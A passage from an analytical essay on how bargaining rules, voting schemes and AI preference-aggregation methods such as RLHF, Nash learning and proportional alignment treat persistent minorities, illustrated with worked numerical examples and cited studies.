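Option B wins if the bargain is measured from the status quo, but option A wins if it is measured from the worst possible outcome, even though both worldviews value the difference between the options the same in either case. Choosing B over A doubles the first worldview's gain when measured from the status quo, but raises it by only 0.02 per cent when measured from the worst outcome. The worldview with more to lose from the worst outcome therefore has less influence when gains are measured from there, as happened to the theory that gives weight to animals when someone proposed the rat experiment.

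John agreed that defaults were a problem, especially for large decisions involving many people, and thought a workable system would probably have to sacrifice somebody or some desirable property. Of the model's features, he cared most about the extra weight Nash bargaining gives to people who would otherwise get little. But he conceded that unless everyone were guaranteed to do at least as well as at the disagreement point, it would no longer be rational for everybody to take part.

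This is a serious concession, because part of his case for Deep Democracy was that most people would prefer it to the default and so had reason to support it. An artificial starting point doesn't give them that reason. If the 30 in the division example would keep 60 under last year's budget but get only 30 from a bargain measured from zero, they would need another reason to accept the bargain.

### Is any starting point neutral?

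In the division example, an arbitrator who can choose the disagreement point can obtain any result. If the no-deal outcome already divides the whole budget, there is no surplus to bargain over, so starting from 90 and 10 gives 90 and 10, and reversing the starting shares reverses the result. Nash's axioms take the disagreement point as given, so they can't rule out either choice.

Random dictatorship gives everyone the same chance of deciding, which seems neutral, but it also assumes that the winner may do anything. Suppose the group could ban a festival that the minority values at 50 and that slightly annoys the majority, so a ban is worth 1 to each majority member. A majority dictator would spend everything on A and ban the festival, so the no-deal payoffs become 70.7 for the majority and −5 for the minority. The Nash solution keeps the festival but gives A about 95 of the budget and B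 about 5. The minority therefore pays about 25 to keep its festival, even though nobody threatened to ban it.

Equal slices of the budget would avoid this, because a right to spend money doesn't include a right to ban festivals. But someone would still have to decide what each person may control, in this case that the budget belongs to everyone equally and the festival belongs to the minority. Even a no-deal outcome in which nothing happens favours people who can manage without the common project. Matthew, for example, would have done worse if the arbitrator had started from silence instead of noise.

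John accepts that Deep Democracy is not neutral about values. An arbitrator could try to avoid value judgements by using the most accurate prediction of what would happen without a deal. That prediction is the right starting point for working out what people would accept, but it doesn't make the result fair, as Sen's example of the desperate worker showed.

The choice of no-deal outcome should therefore depend on what people can reasonably claim before the bargain begins. If the 100 people contributed equally to the budget, equal shares are easy to defend, and the resulting 70 to 30 split has a moral basis as well as a mathematical one. If the 30 contributed 60 of the 100 in the budget, they have a reason to start from (40, 60). They would not have that reason if they were starting with 60 only because last year's committee favoured them.

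## Can bargaining power be equalised?

In the division example, the majority's unearned fallback of 40 raised project A's share from 70 to 82. Several proposals try to remove or limit this kind of advantage by replacing Nash's formula, restricting which fallbacks or threats count, or giving everyone equal means of influence.

### Using a different formula

The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain over its disagreement payoff and makes that gain as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each party could gain if the others got only their disagreement payoffs, and gives everyone the same fraction of that maximum. With a fallback of 40 for the majority and none for the minority, each side could gain at most 60. Both rules then give each side a gain of 30:

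| Rule | No fallbacks (A, B) | Majority has a fallback of 40 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining by headcount | 70, 30 | 82, 18 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50, 50 | 70, 30 |
| Egalitarian | 50, 50 | 70, 30 |

The minority does better under the two alternatives because those rules ignore the size of each camp. But the same fallback is worth 20 to the majority under them and only 12 under Nash bargaining.

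The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ in other cases. Suppose there are no fallbacks and project B can use at most 50. The egalitarian solution still gives each project 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, because the minority can now gain at most 50, while the majority can gain up to 100. The egalitarian solution has a different difficulty, because it needs a common unit for measuring both groups' gains. If we decide that a unit of money does twice as much good for the minority as for the majority, equal gains require only 33.3 for B.

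Gauthier's *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) argues against contraction independence, the axiom that separates Nash's solution from its rivals. That dispute is about how to share the gains. A bargaining solution is a rule that turns a set of feasible payoffs and a disagreement point into an outcome (*Stability, Fairness and random walks*, 2017), so changing the rule does not change the disagreement point.

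*Gains from trade* gives an extreme example using another formula, which divides each party's utility by the difference between its best outcome and its default, then adds the results. In the example, a slug-like creature owns a leaf and a republic controls a galaxy. Because the slug could gain a galaxy, the formula divides its utility by an enormous number, and the republic gets nearly everything it wants.

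### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier restricts the fallbacks that people can bring to a bargain. Under his proviso, adapted from John Locke and Robert Nozick, nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. To decide whether one person has worsened another's position, he asks how the other would have fared if the first had been absent.

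When majority rule was the no-deal outcome, the minority could win 5 units for project B by threatening to blockade project A. The proviso rules out the blockade, but it also rules out the majority's fallback of voting the whole budget to A. If all 100 people contributed equally to the budget, the 30 in the minority would have had 30 units to spend if the majority had been absent, so voting everything to A makes them worse off. The proviso therefore moves the no-deal payoffs from 100 for the majority and 0 for the minority to 70 and 30.

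The proviso doesn't remove advantages that harm nobody. A minority that has saved 40 of its own still gets 58, and the employer in Sen's example still gets 90 of the 100 if he acquired his wealth innocently. It's also unclear what the proviso requires of Matthew and Luke, since each would have every evening to himself if the other were absent.

Gauthier explained in 1979 why his theory needed such a limit. He imagined two peoples on distant islands. The Purples have managed their resources well, while the Greens have squandered theirs and face collapse. Only the Purples can cross the sea, and they could wipe out the Greens without risking serious retaliation. One party among the Purples wants to bargain from the two peoples' present positions. Another, the Hobbists, replies that the proper baseline is what would happen without an agreement, and that without one the Purples would do best to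 kill the Greens and take their land. Gauthier thought this would be wrong even if the Purples felt no concern for the Greens. But he admitted he had no answer to the Hobbists without a proviso, and that his argument from rational choice did not supply one.

Gauthier's later answer concerns whether people will keep their agreements. Suppose slaveholders offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to go on working for them. Both sides gain, because the owners save the cost of guards and the slaves are no longer whipped. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep working on those terms, since only force made the terms attractive. Gauthier concludes that rational people will comply only with bargains that start from an uncoerced position.

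This is a good reason for a slaveholder who needs willing workers, but it doesn't help the Greens, because the Purples need nothing from them. It won't protect any minority whose cooperation the majority doesn't need.

### Rights as fallbacks

A society could raise everyone else's fallback instead of lowering that of the strong. In *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, Studtmann (2025) treats rights as disagreement payoffs, which people keep whether or not they reach a deal. He argues that rational agents who follow a moral rule combining Kantian and utilitarian ideas would choose the highest possible disagreement point. That choice would equalise their bargaining power and match Rawls's first principle of justice, which gives everyone the same basic liberties.

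In the division example, suppose the majority keeps its fallback of 40 and the minority gains a right to 17.1 units for project B. The two fallbacks are then in the same ratio as the bargaining weights, so the division returns to 70 for the majority and 30 for the minority. Each further unit guaranteed to the minority would give it another 0.7 units.

A fixed budget limits how far such rights can rise. Guarantees of 70 and 30 use it up, but so do guarantees of 90 and 10, and in both cases raising one group's guarantee would lower the other's payoff. Making rights as large as possible therefore doesn't settle how large each group's rights should be. The proposal works better for liberties that everyone can have at once. A right to hold the festival from the earlier example would barely reduce the majority's payoff, and it would stop the majority from using the threat of a ban to take about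 25 units of the minority's budget.

Studtmann also proposes his own rule for dividing the surplus, the Kantian solution. It satisfies five fairness axioms but sometimes selects an infeasible outcome, so he treats it as an ideal that the Nash solution can approximate. The construction depends on agents who already accept a moral rule. This is acceptable in a reply to Rawls, who was asking what justice requires, but it gives the Hobbists no reason to change their minds.

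### Basic needs first

Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, proposes raising the fallbacks only of people who would otherwise end up below a minimum standard of living. The parties first bring everyone up to that minimum, then apply the Nash solution to whatever remains. He argues for the minimum on grounds of stability, because people who cannot meet their basic needs have no interest in long-term cooperation.

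Nash bargaining gave the minority the same amount of money whether project B was a clinic its members needed to survive or a fountain. Moehler's solution treats the two cases differently. Suppose the majority has its fallback of 40, and the minority needs a minimum of 25 units for its clinic. The bargain then starts from 40 and 25, which leaves a surplus of 35. Project A gets 64.5 and project B gets 35.5. If B is a fountain, the minimum doesn't apply, so A still gets 82 and B gets 18.

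The minority gets more than its minimum because the 25 units count as a starting point for bargaining and not just as a lower limit. Its share therefore depends on how society defines a minimum standard of living. Moehler assumes that the members of society can agree on a definition, but a majority that has to pay for the minimum has a reason to define it narrowly.

The guarantee also disappears when resources are too scarce. If both parties are below the minimum and the surplus can't lift them both to it, Moehler applies the ordinary Nash solution. Suppose two people with equal weights can share 100, and would get 30 and 0 without a deal. If each needs 50, both get 50. If each needs 51, the surplus is too small and they get 65 and 35, which leaves the weaker person with 15 units less than before.

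A defender could fix this by dividing a shortage more evenly. A strong party that sees no danger in leaving the needy out is harder to answer. Moehler's argument gives that party a reason to pay for the minimum if it wants lasting cooperation, but some rich groups can do without such cooperation. He also argues that rational people would choose his principle behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

### Making threats unprofitable

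The proposals so far change what people have without a deal. A bargaining solution could instead ignore some of their threats. Under Nash's 1953 theory, a party can gain from threats that would hurt the other side more than itself. The same is true under the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, a solution for games in which the players can pay each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor explains that the CoCo value is based on a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's.

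Suppose the majority can decide alone whether to ban the festival. The festival is worth 50 to the minority, and a ban is worth 1 to the majority. The majority's best threat is a ban, which would put it 1 ahead of the minority, whereas the festival puts it 50 behind. Under the CoCo value, the festival goes ahead and the majority collects 25.5 of the minority's 50. It would collect 25 even if it didn't mind the festival.

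Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It lets the majority charge 1 for giving up a ban it actually wants, and nothing if it has no wish for one. When both parties can act, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose one party at random to move first.
2. For each action this party could commit to, find the largest total payoff the two parties could then reach. Subtract the most the other party could get for itself in response. The remainder is what the first mover could keep after paying the other to cooperate.
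3. Give the first mover the highest of these remainders. The other party gets the rest of the largest total available in the whole game.
4. Repeat the calculation with the other party moving first, and average the two results.

Suppose a joint project would pay two parties 50 each, but if either refuses, both get 20. If the first mover commits to the project, the total is 100 and the other party's best payoff is 50, so the first mover keeps 50. Suppose the first mover can also do damage that reduces its own payoff by 5 and the other party's by 20. Under Nash's 1953 theory, this threat raises the first mover's share to 57.5. Under the ROSE calculation, committing to the damage lowers the total to 75 and the other party's best payoff to 30. The first mover could then keep only 45, so it gains nothing from the threat.

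Most real threats are conditional, though, and these can still succeed. Suppose the party that moves first can commit to refusing the project and also doing the damage unless the other hands over 40 of its 50. The other party would end with 10 if it complied and 0 if it didn't, so it complies and the first party gets 90. If only one party can make this threat, it gets 90 when it moves first and 50 when it doesn't, an average of 70. Diffractor acknowledges this weakness. At least more destructive threats don't gain more, since threatening ten times the damage for the same 40 units would still give the party an average of 70.

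The construction also assumes that the parties have a common currency, know each other's payoffs and can rely on promised payments. The party that moves second must do what is best for itself and never retaliate on principle, which excludes people who would rather lose money than give in to an insult.

The ROSE value preserves the advantage that a real fallback gives a party. If the two camps bargain as two parties and the majority would get 40 without a deal, the ROSE value gives project A 70 and project B 30, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. If the majority can vote the whole budget to project A, its best action is worth 100 to it, so the minority gets nothing.

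### Equal chances to apply pressure

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepts that parties to a bargain will use threats and promises, but in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he asks for procedures that give every party an equal opportunity to pressure the others. In his view, a compromise can be fair if people reached it under fair conditions.

A single worker can't do much to hurt a large employer by refusing to work, but labour law can bring workers' collective power closer to the employer's by giving them the right to organise and strike. In the division example, the group could change its rules so that project B also receives money when the talks fail, or so that neither project does.

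Equal pressure is hard to define, since it could mean equal power for each camp or for each person. It can also be risky, because matching threats cancel out in the agreed division but still do damage if the talks fail. If the group can either remove the strong party's threat or give the weak party a matching one, removing the threat is safer.

### Equal budgets of votes

A group can also give everyone equal influence by replacing bargaining with a vote that lets people show what matters most to them. With storable votes, each person has one regular vote on every issue and a stock of bonus votes to add wherever they like. Money and outside options have no direct effect on the count.

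In the three-issue example, suppose each person has ten bonus votes. The 30 can put 330 votes on the third issue. The 70 have 910 votes in total, or about 303 for each issue, so they can't protect all three. They could defend the third only by risking defeat on an issue they value more. But if each person had fewer than six bonus votes, the 70 could outvote the 30 on every issue.

Quadratic voting, associated with the economist Glen Weyl, requires more credits for each additional vote on the same issue, so one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. A voter who thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on every issue will cast votes in proportion to how much she cares about each one. If everyone in the three-issue example has 100 credits and can cast fractions of a vote, a minority member casts about 9.8 votes on the third issue and a majority member about 1.5, so the minority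 wins it by about 295 votes to 108. A minority of 14 out of 100 would still win, but one of 13 would lose.

Quadratic voting creates an incentive to cheat. Someone who spends 100 credits on one issue gets 10 votes, but if she registers twice and spends 50 credits under each name, she gets about 14. The system therefore needs reliable checks on who is voting.

Neither quadratic voting nor storable votes helps the minority in a single vote on the whole budget, because its 30 members have no other decisions on which to save votes. The group could instead vote separately on each unit of money. Under quadratic voting, people who value every unit equally would spread their credits evenly, so the majority would still win every unit. With storable votes, the minority could do better by concentrating its votes on units the majority can't predict. If each person has 100 votes to place freely and in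 secret, and each camp coordinates, the standard solution for such contests gives the minority about 21 of the 100 units.

### The experiment on storable votes

Casella and colleagues tested storable votes with 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. In most sessions, the students formed committees of five in which three members always opposed the other two. Each committee voted on two proposals, and every member had one regular vote on each plus two bonus votes. Members learned how much the first proposal was worth to them, between 1 and 100, before deciding how many votes to cast on it. Any votes left over went to the second. The committees changed after each round, for up to 30 rounds, but each student stayed in the majority or the minority throughout. Students earned money in proportion to the value of the decisions they won.

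In some sessions, everyone on the same side valued a proposal equally. In others, the computer drew each person's value separately:

| Committees | Minority wins, predicted | Minority wins, observed | Minority payoff as a share of majority payoff, predicted | The same, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2, same values within each side | 25% | 20–25% | 38.5% | 33–45% |
| 3 against 2, separate values | 19% | About 15% | 26% | 16–20% |
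| 5 against 4, separate values | 25% | About 23% | 36% | 30% |

All these figures would have been zero under ordinary majority voting. The minority gained most when its members cared about the same proposals, because they then saved their votes for those proposals.

Storable votes had a mixed effect on total payoffs. On a scale where random decisions score 0 and the best possible decisions score 100, they scored on average 2 points above majority voting when each side shared the same values, and almost 10 points below it when values were separate. Minorities did well under storable votes, but total payoffs fell short of the theoretical predictions, which were a gain of 7 points in the first case and a loss of 4 in the second.

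The best strategy is difficult to find, and the students often missed it. But they usually cast more votes when they cared more, which was enough to produce most of the predicted benefit for the minority. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey had found the same pattern without fixed minorities, so complexity is probably not a decisive objection.

The minority's size is a more serious limit. If the members of each side share the same values and everyone has two bonus votes to use across two issues, the majority can win every time unless the minority makes up at least two fifths of the group. The committees of three against two were at that limit. A minority of 30 in 100 would never win under the same rules. The theorem that storable votes can raise average welfare in these cases also requires the majority to be less than twice as large as the minority, so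 it does not cover a 70 to 30 division. Minorities below two fifths need more issues or more bonus votes to win.

*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) asked voters in student elections at Columbia University where they would use a single bonus vote, then simulated the results. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest, and its wins raised total welfare 85 to 95 per cent of the time. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) studied elections in which each person has as many votes as there are seats and can give several to one candidate. Its theory predicts that minority turnout rises relative to the majority's and that the minority wins more seats. A laboratory experiment in which voting was costly supported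 these predictions.

Under vote budgets, the majority can also use the agenda to make threats again. If it puts a festival ban on the ballot, even one it doesn't want, the minority may have to spend most of its votes saving the festival and then lose the third issue. A group that adopts vote budgets therefore needs rules about who can propose what, or rights that keep some subjects off the ballot.

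### Who would agree to equal power?

A party has no self-interested reason to join an equalised bargain that gives it less than it could get without a deal. A strong majority with a fallback of 40 would prefer 82 to 70, but it would still gain from an equalised deal that gave it 70. A minority with the same fallback would lose by accepting 30.

A possible compromise is to equalise as far as the real fallbacks allow. In the last row below, the employer and worker from Sen's example count as equal parties:

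| No-deal payoffs | Nash bargaining | Equalised shares | Equalised, with nobody below their fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority 40, minority 0 | 82, 18 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| Majority 0, minority 40 | 42, 58 | 70, 30 | 60, 40 |
| Employer 80, worker 0 | 90, 10 | 50, 50 | 80, 20 |

The last column resembles the "pragmatic ethic" of Vohra and Ray. It satisfies individual rationality and doubles the worker's share compared with Nash bargaining. But the employer is no better off than without a deal, so he might need slightly more than 80 to sign, and he has good reason to hold out for 90 if he can. The worker still gets only a fifth of the money, and would get more only if someone made the employer pay it or the employer thought he should.

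There is some reason to hope for the second. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman note in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* that earlier research found widespread egalitarian intuitions, although some theories of moral psychology predict that people's judgements will follow bargaining strength. They suggest that which of these holds depends on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. If so, the same people might favour equal shares of a common budget but accept unequal ones in a wage negotiation. A group that presents its decision as a negotiation may then weaken the sense of fairness it needs.

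Enforcement is more dependable, but it requires someone strong enough to provide it. A state can tax an employer or set a minimum wage. But a persistent minority usually needs protection from the majority that controls the state, and that majority can repeal a vote budget or a guaranteed minimum once it becomes inconvenient. Such rules are easiest to adopt while people still expect to lose sometimes, which is also when a minority needs them least.

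## How do AI methods for combining people's preferences treat minorities?

When people disagree about how a chatbot should answer, its developers face the same problem as the 70 and the 30. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any possible answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

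Nobody bargains during this process or can block the result by refusing it, so a good fallback gives a group no advantage. A group's influence depends on its share of the comparisons. A minority that makes up 30 per cent of the users but 10 per cent of the people making comparisons has a weight of 10 per cent.

### How a majority of comparisons becomes a single answer

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. Most reward models assume that the odds of someone preferring A are e raised to the power of A's score minus B's. To match this 70–30 split, A's score must therefore be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. A chatbot that only maximises its score will then always give answer A. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that the same happens even with a majority only slightly above half.

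In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. If it originally gave both answers equally often, the odds of A after training are

(0.7/0.3)^(1/λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ at 1, the chatbot gives the minority's answer 30 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.5, it does so about 16 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.1, about once in 4,800 answers. The minority's share therefore depends on a technical setting that has nothing to do with fairness.

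When there are more than two answers, RLHF without the penalty selects the winner of a Borda count, in which an answer gets a point each time a person ranks it above another answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so the chatbot answers red although three of the five people like blue best.

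Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect, but the minority gets its favourite colour and the majority gets its second choice. A Borda count can protect a minority when the majority finds the minority's favourite tolerable. This protection is fragile, because blue would win by three votes to two if green were not an option. The majority could also make blue win by pretending to like green better than red, which would give blue 6 points, green 5 and red 4.

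Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Distortion is the largest factor by which a voting rule can fall short of the highest possible total utility because it lacks this information. Taking the figures in the three-issue example at face value, the majority's win on the third issue is worth 70 in total and the minority's would be worth 240, so the shortfall is a factor of about 3.4. A rule with low distortion would help a minority that cares intensely, but it could still leave one that cares no more than the majority does with nothing, as the utilitarian rule does in the division example.

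### Averaging people's values

An earlier approach was to average people's values directly. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating from these judgments how much weight each person gives to features such as the number of victims and their ages. The car would then score its options using the average of everyone's weights.

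Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this does to a minority. In their model, everybody in a group has the same weights, which we can draw as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the two groups' arrows determines how often they disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all cases, and at 180 degrees about all of them. The average of the arrows points somewhere between them, and the minority wins this fraction of the disputed cases:

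(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

For a minority of 30 per cent, the results are as follows if everyone is honest:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30 per cent of the disputes, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. When the two arrows point in opposite directions, the minority's weights shorten the average but leave it pointing in the majority's direction, and the car's choices depend only on that direction.

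The minority does even worse if people report their weights strategically. Suppose the majority cares only about saving more lives and the minority only about saving younger people, so their arrows are at 90 degrees. If we write the weight on numbers first and the weight on youth second, the honest reports are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.7, 0.3), and the minority wins 26 per cent of the disputes. But the majority can instead report (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted to save older people. The average becomes

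0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

The minority's concern has disappeared, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve on this by changing its own report, so the two reports form an equilibrium.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one definite report. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. With a minority of 30 per cent, it exists only if the angle is below about 155 degrees. At larger angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that the groups don't need to conspire for these results to hold, as long as people know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

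Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the incentive to lie, but the majority would then win every dispute even when everyone was honest. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, also removes that incentive and gives the minority its 30 per cent on average, but few people would want a lottery to decide who dies.

### Nash learning is not Nash bargaining

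Nash learning from human feedback, a newer alternative to RLHF, has a misleading name because it refers to the Nash equilibrium, not Nash bargaining. The Nash equilibrium concerns players who choose their strategies independently. Training is a contest between two policies, or ways of answering questions. Each policy produces an answer, and the winner is the answer that a randomly chosen person would prefer. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any rival. The same people judge both policies, so the policies don't represent the majority and the minority. The method has no disagreement payoffs and doesn't require anyone's consent.

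Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each answer. One answer's margin over another is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other, and a lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it by this margin on average. In the division example, a lottery that gives B a probability of p loses to A by an average of 40p votes, so the only maximal lottery always picks A. The 30 get nothing, whereas Nash bargaining by headcount would give them 30 per cent. In the colour example, blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always picks blue.

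The paper counts this as an advantage over RLHF, because its test for a good method is that an answer most people rank first should win. A persistent minority would dispute that test, because the minority is certain to lose whenever the majority agrees on an answer, just as it is under ordinary majority voting.

A small group can do better when the majority is divided. Suppose there are three camps:

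| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | Red | Blue | Green |
| 35 people | Green | Red | Blue |
| 25 people | Blue | Green | Red |

Red beats blue by 75 to 25, blue beats green by 65 to 35, and green beats red by 60 to 40, so every colour loses to another. The maximal lottery gives green a probability of 50 per cent, red 30 per cent and blue 20 per cent. All three camps now have a chance, but their chances don't match their sizes. In a cycle like this, each colour's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Green's camp of 35 does better than red's camp of 40 because red's 50-vote win over blue is the largest of the three margins.

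### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues developed a training method that aims for proportional results. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same answer first, and they ask for four properties:

- Monotonicity: if an answer moves up in people's rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everybody prefers one answer to another, the policy favours it too.
- Population-proportional alignment: each group's favourite gets at least a fraction α of the group's share of the population. With α at 1, a group of 30 per cent sees its favourite at least 30 per cent of the time.
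- Population-bounded manipulability: there is a limit, which rises with a group's size, on how likely the group can make its favourite by misreporting.

RLHF and Nash learning lack the last two properties. Random dictatorship has all four, but developers can't calculate it from comparisons between pairs of answers. Suppose half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but B is now the favourite of half the people. Because the comparisons are the same in both cases, no method that uses only comparisons can determine how many people rank B first.

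The new method therefore uses upper limits on the percentage of people who could have each answer as their favourite. If only 40 per cent of people prefer red to blue, at most 40 per cent can have red as their favourite. To set the limit for each answer, the method finds the rival that does best against it and takes the percentage of people who prefer the answer to that rival. It then scales the limits so that they add up to 100 per cent and uses them as probabilities. In the division example, the limits are 70 and 30 per cent, which already add up to 100. In the example with five people, blue gets 60 per cent and red 40 per cent. Unlike the maximal lottery, the method also gives the three camps exactly 40, 35 and 25 per cent.

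The limits are less accurate when every comparison is a tie. With three possible answers, each then has a limit of 50 per cent and gets a third. A group that makes up half the population therefore gets two thirds of its proportional share, while an answer that is nobody's favourite may also get a third. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all cases, which is a tenth when there are 20 answers. Developers can calculate the guarantee for their own data by dividing one by the sum of the limits.

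The protection against lying is also partial. The theorem ensures that a group of 30 per cent can't raise its favourite's probability above 65 per cent by misreporting, but that limit still leaves a lot of room for manipulation.

Proportional alignment considers only people's first choices, so it can miss trades that would benefit both groups. Suppose the policy has to choose among three packages from the three-issue example: the majority wins everything, the minority wins everything, or the minority wins only the third issue. The method gives these packages probabilities of about 54, 23 and 23 per cent. The third package, a compromise, gets some probability even though nobody ranks it first, but Nash bargaining would choose it every time. The expected payoffs are 7.5 for the majority and 4.2 for the minority, compared with 9 and 8 under Nash bargaining.

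For developers who want to favour popular answers without ignoring the rest, the paper adds a setting β that multiplies each answer's limit u by e^(βu) before the scaling. When β is 0, the method is unchanged. When β is 1, the 30 in the division example would get 22 per cent, and when it is 10, they would get less than 1 per cent. No method can both guarantee every group some part of its share and always choose an answer that beats all the others in pairwise votes.

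Kim and colleagues first tested the new method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured the win rate, which is how often people would prefer the recommended film to one picked at random, and how much of its proportional share the worst-served group received. RLHF and Nash learning had win rates of 78 and 77 per cent, but gave the worst-served group nothing. The new method with β at 0 had a win rate of 60 per cent, but gave that group 49 per cent of its share. Misreporting raised a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. Under the new method with β at 1, misreporting raised it by less than a tenth of a point.

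They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared the results with those of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The colour test used 1,000 simulated people and ten colours. In the other two tests, another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the comparisons for groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles.

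| Test | Method | Win rate against the original model | Worst-served group's part of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Proportional (β = 0) | 62% | 9% |
| Colours | DPO | 86% | 0% |
| Expertise | Proportional (β = 0) | 76% | 14% |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 13% |
| Style | Proportional (β = 0) | 84% | 50% |
| Style | DPO | 85% | 38% |

The method helped the worst-served group in all three tests, but in two of them that group still got less than a sixth of its share. The improvement on expertise is too small to mean much, especially since GPT-4.1 also had to classify the answers. These experiments show that developers can train a language model this way, but they don't yet show that developers can give real minorities a proportional voice.

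### Can a consistent ranking prefer a coin toss?

RLHF puts all the probability on one answer partly because it ranks lotteries over answers by their average score. If A scores higher than B, no mixture of the two can have a higher average than A alone. Nash bargaining often ranks a mixture above either answer alone, so it violates a standard condition for rational choice.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) is an economics paper, but its argument applies to any system that chooses for a group. Peitler and Schlag require an arbitrator's ranking of lotteries to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for maximising expected utility. One of these is independence, which requires that an arbitrator who prefers one outcome to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportions.

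Suppose two people have no fallbacks, and each outcome gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. The Nash solution is a coin toss, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. An arbitrator who follows it must strictly prefer the coin toss to the first person winning. The coin toss gives each person an even chance of winning, so by independence the arbitrator must prefer the second person winning to the first person winning. But the arbitrator also strictly prefers the coin toss to the second person winning, so the same reasoning gives the opposite preference. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, as does any efficient rule that treats both people alike in a symmetric case. Peitler and Schlag say this result is well known.

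They conclude that an arbitrator should use a different rule. It divides each person's gain by the most she could gain without leaving anyone worse off than at the disagreement point, and picks the outcome where these fractions have the largest sum. This rule still gives the minority the third issue in the three-issue example, but in the division example it gives the whole budget to A, because moving a unit to B helps 30 people and hurts 70. If the minority has a fallback of 40, the minority gets exactly 40.

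The independence condition therefore harms a minority with nothing to trade. The condition makes sense for one person, who has no reason to prefer a coin toss between two prizes to the better prize. But when two people want different outcomes, a coin toss gives each of them a chance, which choosing either outcome outright does not. Anyone who thinks this matters can reasonably reject independence for group decisions.

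### What people think is the best compromise

Moore and colleagues tested whether people's judgements of a compromise agree more with the Nash product or with the sum of utilities. Participants in the United States read about three health proposals and how each would affect three groups. Depending on the version, the benefits were shorter waits, less travel, lower costs or longer lives. The main set of cases used only the values 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of the 19,657 possible cases, so they drew 18 cases from those 162 and added others in which the rules agreed.

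Participants saw a chart showing the sum as each proposal's area, a chart showing the product as its volume, both charts or neither. Each version produced 216 responses to cases where the two rules recommended different proposals. With charts, between 67 and 76 per cent of responses matched the Nash product and between 11 and 18 per cent matched the sum. Without charts, the preference for the product was weaker, at 54 per cent to 17 per cent, but people also seemed to find that version difficult. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of responses in that version chose it, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

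The researchers gave the same cases to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did when the rules disagreed, but its choices were less like people's when the rules agreed. In the main set of cases, it chose the recommended proposal more often than chance only if its instructions described the product. It could usually find the larger sum or product when asked to, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Smaller models were closer to guessing. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

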